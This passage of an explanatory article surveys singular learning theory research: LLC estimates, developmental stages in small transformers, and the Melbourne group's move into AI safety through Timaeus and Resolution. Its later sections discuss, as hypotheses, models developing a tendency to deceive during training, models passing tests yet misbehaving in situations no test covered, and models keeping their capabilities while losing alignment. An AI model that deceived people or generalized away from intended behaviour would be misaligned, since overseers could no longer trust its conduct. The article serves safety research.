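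They then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss plateaued at values matching those of the known critical points, and each drop to a lower plateau came with a rise in the estimated LLC. So the same solutions appear in both kinds of learning, but the jumps between them don't match one for one. Training never made the jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior. The longest sequence of jumps went through variants of the square to the 5-gon, and ended at the 5-gon with a positive bias. According to the table, that solution has the same LLC as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the posterior should put more weight on the 6-gon at every sample size, ignoring the formula's smaller terms.

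Because of this mismatch, Chen and colleagues proposed only a one-way connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. Every jump they observed raised the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis typically requires. Their analysis suggested a Bayesian counterpart for all but two of the jumps. It was inconclusive for those two because the constant terms in the free energy matter at small sample sizes.

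This is decent support from a very small network. The experimenters started some training runs near a square so that training would pass through high-loss solutions. The estimator also gave negative values at the most degenerate squares, so only the ordering of the LLCs is informative there.

### Stages in two small transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of a language model in this way. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the LLC at many points during training and used the shape of the curve to divide training into stages. Murfet had the idea for the method, Wang led the language experiments, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus led the regression experiments. Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text, Carroll helped with the coding and analysis, and Wei advised on the estimation.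 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2025.

They studied two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It had two layers of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier parts of its input. The other had about 50,000 parameters. Each sequence it received contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a different hidden linear rule, and it had to predict the next output.

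A stage boundary is a plateau in the LLC curve, a point where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. Having found the boundaries, the researchers looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure between them. The language model had five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
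| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

Induction heads let a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into three pieces. After the induction heads form, the model predicts the later pieces much better if the name has already appeared.

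The regression transformer also developed in five stages. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. During these two stages, many of its normalisation weights shrank to zero and the LLC fell. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage.

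The first four language stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, and all five regression stages appeared in every run. Measures of curvature detected only one of the regression transformer's four stage boundaries. This supports the group's earlier argument that degeneracy carries information that curvature does not.

These stages are long. The model took 39,000 steps to learn to use the examples in the regression task, and the fourth stage lasted 194,000. Timaeus explained in early 2024 that the transitions were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense but "not necessarily fast" when measured in training steps. The researchers therefore borrowed the term "developmental stages" from developmental biology. This term also makes the claim more modest, since one can find a stage in a training run without showing that the posterior has a phase transition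 there.

The stages are better established than the interpretation of the LLC curve. The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough spring, and they call the reason this works an open problem. They also departed from the prescribed temperature. For the language model, they set nβ to about 22, whereas the original formula would give about 72,000 for a million sequences, so the walk explored the loss at a much coarser scale. The exact stage boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

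The LLC also fell during LM3 and during the two late regression stages. In the usual account of Bayesian phase transitions, the loss falls and the LLC rises, as in Chen's polygons. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full theory of these stages. They also did not show that degeneracy causes the changes, despite the word "drives" in the title. They call the results preliminary evidence of a link and leave the causal question to future work.

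### Attention heads and temporary solutions

A single LLC for a whole network shows when something changes, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) restricted the random walk to the weights of one attention head, and sometimes also replaced the training text with another kind of data. Heads with the same function had LLC curves of similar shape over training. In the second layer, heads that memorised many phrases ended with higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule. Two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text but different ones on computer code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the one with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. This evidence is useful because the researchers first saw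 the difference in the LLC and then confirmed it with a separate method.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-off from Carroll's thesis during training. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a regression task with a fixed set of hidden rules. They varied the number of rules from one to 32,768, and also tested an unlimited supply. With an intermediate number of rules, a transformer first approached a general method that works for any rule (ridge regression) and later specialised in the rules it had seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a move from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one, and their LLC estimates support that explanation. Accuracy alone would explain the later specialisation, but not why the transformer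 approached the general method first.

### How far to trust the estimates

All of these studies need LLC estimates that are at least in the right order. Wang and colleagues said they could not guarantee the values for transformers but had reason to trust the ordering. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested this more strictly in *From Global to Local*. Hitchcock did the work as a doctoral candidate at Melbourne and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

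Existing proofs of SGLD's correctness as a sampler assume that the slope of the loss does not grow too quickly with distance from a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. The loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the slope already grows like the cube of the distance. Related results show that the sampler diverges when it uses the full dataset at each step and the slope grows faster than linearly. Theory therefore does not yet explain why the local estimates succeed.

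Their benchmark also fixes the weakness in the earlier accuracy check. Using newer mathematical results, they calculated the exact LLC at the point where each walk starts, both at the most degenerate solutions and at more typical ones. They compared five samplers, on networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions and up to about 10,000 for the typical ones. Plain SGLD, which the earlier studies used, was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant share of its runs diverged. A variant called RMSPropSGLD, which adjusts the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks more accurately, but its estimates were biased upward at typical solutions.

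Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared the two samplers on attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true LLC is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

This weakens the earlier results somewhat but doesn't overturn them. If SGLD's error depends on how degenerate a solution is, part of a rise or fall in the measured LLC could come from the sampler. But an error that makes degenerate solutions look more degenerate would exaggerate a real difference more often than reverse it. The stages in the transformers also coincide with changes that other measurements detect. I therefore trust large changes in the LLC curves more than small ones. Deep linear networks are only one kind of degenerate model, so the errors in transformers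 could be different.

Better samplers would also help other work that depends on local sampling. In 2025 Garrett Baker, Wang, Hoogland, Vinayak Pathak and Murfet used it to study small language models through susceptibilities, which measure how an average over the samples responds to a small change in the data.

The LLC also appears in other research. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses it as the main tool for tracking how small transformers learn to sort, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes it in an appendix. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival measure of the volume around a trained network. It criticises the LLC's spring as "ad-hoc" and its sampling as slow, since the walk may need many passes through the data. Its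 own measure needs only a few samples and can work far from a minimum, because it can count the parameters that keep the network's outputs nearly the same instead of those that keep the loss low. The criticism of the spring is partly fair, since the stage studies need a strong spring to get stable estimates in the middle of training.

According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, researchers have used LLC-based methods on language models of up to 100 million parameters. The largest deep linear networks in the accuracy checks were the same size, but the language models still have no known LLC values to compare the estimates with.

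## How the group's work and people entered AI safety

Murfet took up SLT to understand learning machines and at first saw no use for it in AI safety. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who by 2023 was a doctoral student at University College London, wrote to ask what the theory could say about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Murfet told Filan that he never got to the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think SLT was useful for alignment. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistical learning theory. He also saw a wide gap between Bayesian learning and how real networks are trained.

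Murfet already took the underlying problem seriously. He had read a lot of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned decades ago that people might build machines whose purposes they could not correct. But Murfet had not thought the problem was pressing, "because AI didn't work". He later came to believe that AI was going to work, but he didn't connect this to Wiener's warning until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions made him do so.

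AI progress also weakened his reason for doing mathematics. He saw his work as a small addition to human understanding, made perhaps decades before someone else would have made it. If machines could soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents, saving those decades would no longer matter much. He found it increasingly hard to carry on as before.

Murfet said that many conversations helped him reach this point, and he singled out those with Farrugia-Roberts, his former master's student, who probably cared about alignment the most of the people around him and was the one he talked to most about it. Murfet credited these talks with helping to persuade him, and did not attribute any particular technical idea to them. By mid-2023 he had his own rough proposal to study how structure forms in a network, much as developmental biologists study an embryo. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan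 van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed it further.

### From the Berkeley meeting to Timaeus

SLT and alignment researchers met in Berkeley in June and July 2023. Watanabe gave the keynote, and the organisers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures. Carroll timed his online series on SLT to coincide with the meeting.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) set out a new research agenda on 12 July. Murfet was one of its four authors, and Carroll commented on a draft. Interpretability researchers usually take a finished network apart to find the circuits inside it. The agenda proposed following those circuits as they form, one phase transition at a time. Its working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to make them a good way to organise the subject.

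The agenda borrowed an idea from logic, the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which one can read certain programs as a record of the steps that built them. Similarly, one could perhaps read a trained network as a record of its transitions. The agenda cited Waring's thesis and the paper by Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge as preliminary work in this direction, so Murfet's earlier research on program synthesis was also part of the background.

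The intended safety application was to detect structural changes during training and trace them to a subset of the weights, so that researchers would know when and where to look for something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. Ideally, they could intervene before it formed or stop the training run.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought this undersold the idea. He argued in a comment that when a network changes slowly, an observer can see where its behaviour is heading and has time to react, so sudden changes matter most for safety. Another commenter asked whether one could predict a transition. Murfet replied that in the group's limited experience λ seemed to show a transition earlier than training or test performance did, but he didn't know if that was early enough to detect a structure as it started to form.

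Timaeus followed in October 2023, with Hoogland as executive director and Murfet, still at Melbourne, as research director. Its first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, led mainly by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Timaeus hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million the following year. It also planned to draw established scientists into alignment and to pilot a course at Melbourne called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety".

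The Melbourne group supplied much of the early research. Timaeus acknowledged that two of the first papers it listed were mostly or entirely finished before it existed. Its initial list of collaborators included Wei, Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts, Furman and the Melbourne doctoral students. Timaeus noted that being listed did not imply endorsement of its views, so the list is evidence of joint work but not of what each person thought about AI risk.

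### The argument from data to safety

The group makes its fullest case for its relevance to alignment in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the observation that most alignment methods work by changing what a model trains on. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or reward the answers that people prefer. Patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside the model, and these structures determine how it behaves. Developers therefore program behaviour indirectly, without much understanding of the steps in between.

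Training data also rarely determine which solution a model will find. Because networks are large and degenerate, many settings of the weights reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the problem in different ways. Passing tests is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe, since two such models can score equally well on every test developers run and then behave differently in a situation no test covered.

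SLT raises a further worry, which applies even when the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. The intended solution may have the lowest loss but be complicated, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a cruder solution fits slightly worse but has a lower λ. As with Murfet's two minima, the posterior then puts more weight on the cruder solution until there are enough data, so developers may at first get a simplification of what they asked for. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware could make this worse, since compression also sacrifices accuracy for simplicity.

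This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment, by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached a simple general method before specialising in the rules they had seen. The result supports the predicted order, from simple to complex, but it is not an example of misalignment, because the simple solution was the one that worked on any rule and was arguably the better behaviour. The argument also depends on the misaligned solution being the simpler one, which is a reasonable assumption for crude shortcuts but a less obvious one for something like elaborate deception.

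Murfet told Filan about a related concern, taken from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many things in the world, and a model trained on enough data may learn them deeply. The patterns that developers add to make the model behave well may be shallower, so in unfamiliar situations it could keep its abilities but stop behaving well. Deep linear networks give this some support, because they learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

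Filan objected that it wasn't obvious what SLT would do about this. Murfet answered that one would need to know which structures in a model are robust and which are fragile. He thought extensions of SLT might eventually measure this, but called the account a motivating story without much support yet.

Murfet also used SLT to criticise some existing arguments about alignment. Paul Christiano and Hubinger had reasoned about what training might produce by analogy with a preference for short programs. Murfet pointed out that λ is not the same as program length. At a meeting near Oxford, he and his student Will Troiani had the idea that, in a Turing-machine setting, the posterior favours programs that still work after small errors, even if they are longer. He saw a possible parallel in neural networks, where a backup attention head sometimes takes over when another fails, but said this was speculation.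 The result removes one of the reasons people gave for concern about dangerous solutions, but doesn't refute the concern itself.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two lines of research. "Learning to read" would give interpretability a mathematical foundation, and "learning to write", which they also call "patterning", would be a science of choosing data to produce the structures one wants. Reinforcement learning makes both harder, because a model that acts in the world also influences the data it learns from.

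They answer two possible criticisms. The first is that trial and error will be enough to make AI safe, as it has been for making AI more capable. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. The comparison makes it plausible that some theory will be necessary, though it doesn't show that SLT is the right one. The second criticism is that nobody can understand these systems well enough. They concede it is "quite plausible" that the understanding needed for safety is out of reach, but they think recent progress in interpretability justifies trying.

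The preprint lists Murfet, Wei, Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll and Wang among its authors, but not Lau, Furman or Hitchcock. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), a later summary of the argument, also names Furman as a co-author of the preprint.

### What Carroll, Wang and Furman have written

Carroll was cautious when he introduced SLT to alignment researchers in June 2023. He opened *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* with a warning about the theory's relevance to deep learning and its potential application to alignment. He nevertheless went on to work in the area, and now describes his focus as how models generalise and how this relates to alignment.

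Wang entered AI safety after a doctorate in combinatorics and a couple of years as a software engineer at startups. Wang found Timaeus through an online job board and the forum LessWrong while looking for work, and by June 2024 led its research on language models. Wang's essay from that month, *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, is mostly career advice. It also argues that governance may provide some time, and that testing and controlling AI systems may provide more. Interpretability could then work for long enough to let other solutions mature. Wang thinks no single research area is likely to be both complete and quick enough to suffice alone, and so advises newcomers to worry less about finding the most important area than about finding one that suits them.

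Furman's January 2026 essay, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, is about how deep learning works and bears on safety only indirectly. Furman hypothesizes that training a network amounts to an efficient search for simple programs that explain the data. Furman says the idea is not original and that many researchers at leading AI companies already hold some version of it. In the discussion that followed, Furman distinguished between a network's weights, the "effective program" they implement, and the function that program computes. Degeneracy can make the effective program far simpler than one would expect from the number of weights, and Furman looks to SLT to make the notion precise.

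If the hypothesis is right, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling on what deep learning can do, though data and efficiency may still limit it. Networks would also contain real algorithms for interpretability researchers to find.

Furman thinks the Bayesian theory only partly explains how networks learn by gradient descent. Some functions have outputs that no fast procedure can tell apart from random ones. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could find such a function, because some setting of a large network's weights encodes it. Gradient descent could not do so in a reasonable time, since that would break modern cryptography. What gradient descent learns early also affects what it can learn later, which is not true of Bayesian learning. Furman guessed that the Bayesian account might be about 80% of the explanation. The rest matters because the position paper's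 argument depends on gradient descent tending to find roughly the solutions that have high posterior probability.

### Whether phase transitions are common enough

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* listed several ways the agenda could fail. Phase transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually. They might be too frequent to sort through, or so large that each involved most of the network. The structures might also be too isolated for researchers to combine them into an understanding of the whole network. In its launch announcement, Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew was that transitions might be rare. It replied that developmental interpretability was a good investment if many important structures formed in transitions, and that finding out whether they did was one of its first priorities.

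Four months later, Timaeus reported success, though with slower developmental stages rather than sudden transitions. It did not expect all structure to form in stages, but thought enough did to make the approach viable. The main evidence came from the toy model of superposition and the two small transformers. These results are a reasonable basis for continuing the research, though they are only weak evidence about large models. A few months later, Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear whether phase transitions were relevant at that scale.

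The change also weakens Wentworth's argument. If stages can last as long as those in the regression transformer, an observer may have plenty of time to see where the network is heading. Stages could still help researchers decide where to look, but not all of them have the danger that Wentworth attributed to sudden changes.

Kosoy made a different criticism in a later review of the agenda. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but wasn't convinced that phase transitions should be at its centre. She argued that SLT might explain generalisation whether or not there are transitions, and that this would matter more. She also thought the agenda lacked a link between Bayesian inference and a practical learning algorithm, and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models.

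The group's work has since moved in the direction she suggested. The 2025 position paper is about data and generalisation, and uses developmental stages only as supporting evidence. Its argument would therefore still hold if phase transitions turned out to be rare, although nobody has settled how common they are in large models.

In early 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this removed its biggest concerns about tractability. Running them on models that large is progress, but it doesn't show that the measurements are accurate at that size.

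### Whether the work speeds up capabilities

The other objection is that a better theory of deep learning could help companies build more powerful AI sooner. In 2023 Timaeus said it was taking advice on this and promised to have institutional arrangements for handling the risk by the end of its first research sprint. It also addressed the risk of drawing more scientists into the field, saying they would become interested in alignment anyway as the dangers grew more visible.

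Murfet discussed the question at length with Filan in 2024 and admitted that he had no systematic way of deciding it. A single theoretical advance can suddenly explain many things, so its consequences are hard to predict. He thought SLT might do real harm if AI progress would otherwise stall until someone understood learning better, because SLT might supply the missing insight. If companies could reach dangerous systems without new theory, he thought SLT would add little harm.

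He leaned towards the second possibility, because AI had become more capable with almost no help from theory. He suspected that alignment was a different kind of problem and might need theory. He thought it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. But he said he would reconsider if AI progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

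The 2025 paper *SLT for AI Safety* states that the methods for aligning models and for making them more capable are essentially the same, apart from the choice of data. It accepts that progress on SLT would "increase the risk burden" on other areas of safety, but argues that this progress may still be necessary.

In the essay, Wang attributes the disagreement partly to researchers judging each other by their own tolerance for risk. They choose their area according to how much risk they accept, then see those who accept more as reckless and those who accept less as too cautious. Wang argues that the best amount of accidentally harmful research is more than zero, but does not conclude that all positions are equally good.

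Events since 2024 fit Murfet's second possibility better than his first. In 2026, Timaeus researchers helped launch a new organisation, Resolution. Its announcement described AI models already contributing to mathematical research, including the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. AI reached this level without SLT, so the theory is less likely to have been the missing ingredient, though it could still make later systems cheaper or better. Resolution's policy is to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing work for possible misuse.

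### Where people went

Timaeus grew from four people to eight by early 2025, when it had about $2.5 million for the year. According to Resolution, Murfet gave up tenure to direct research there.

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute founded a non-profit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch on 15 June. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Geoffrey Irving, who had been the Institute's chief scientist. Two weeks after the launch, they renamed the non-profit Resolution because a new software verification company was already using the name Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

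SLT is one part of Resolution's wider programme. Resolution expects SLT to show when during training an intervention would have the most effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. For that it turns to scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution a grant of up to $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's first grant, but it pays for many lines of research, so it is not a good measure of confidence in SLT.

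Carroll worked independently on a grant from Lightspeed Grants before joining the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in a post that Timaeus jointly funded. He works on SLT-based tools for checking that AI systems are safe. Farrugia-Roberts was a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge in October 2023 and had moved to Oxford's computer science department by the time of the position paper.

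The others' 2026 positions are less certain. Wang was at Timaeus in early 2025 and may have moved to Resolution with its other researchers, but the launch announcement names only the founders. Furman's essay shows continued work on SLT in January 2026, but it doesn't make the employer clear. Hitchcock was still a Melbourne doctoral candidate in 2025. The list of papers in Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* includes 2025 work by Lau with Murfet and Timaeus, and by Troiani with Murfet, but co-authorship doesn't establish where Lau or Troiani works.

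The SLT group at the University of Melbourne probably no longer exists in its earlier form, now that both Wei and Murfet have left. Furman and Hitchcock still listed Melbourne affiliations in 2025, so the work did not stop immediately. Some Resolution researchers also work remotely from the city.
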